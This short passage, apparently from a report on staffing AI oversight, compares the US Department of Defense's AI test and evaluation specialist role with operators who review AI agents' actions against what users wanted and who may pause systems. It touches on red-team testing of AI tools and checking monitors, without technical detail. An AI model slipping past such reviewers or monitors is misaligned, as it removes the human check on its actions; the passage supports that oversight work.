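The US Department of Defense (DoD) framework comes closer to describing the work. It developed partly from NICE and has 74 work roles, according to the DoD CIO's *Cyber Workforce Framework*. In April, AFCEA (2026), an association for defence and technology professionals, published a list that includes 11 data and AI roles, among them an AI risk and ethics specialist and an AI test and evaluation specialist.

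*AI Test & Evaluation Specialist*, from DoD Cyber Exchange, describes a specialist who has to make sure that AI systems are trustworthy and remain so. The specialist's tasks include measuring how effective and robust AI tools are, attacking them under realistic conditions, and reporting faults with possible solutions. These skills are useful for checking a monitor before a client installs it or after a model changes. They are less relevant to triage, in which an operator has a few minutes to compare an agent's actions with what its user wanted.

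The DoD's specialist "communicates results and concerns to leadership", while a bank's reviewer should have enough influence to get a model changed. An employer that copies the DoD's description for its own operators should therefore also state which systems they may pause without approval.
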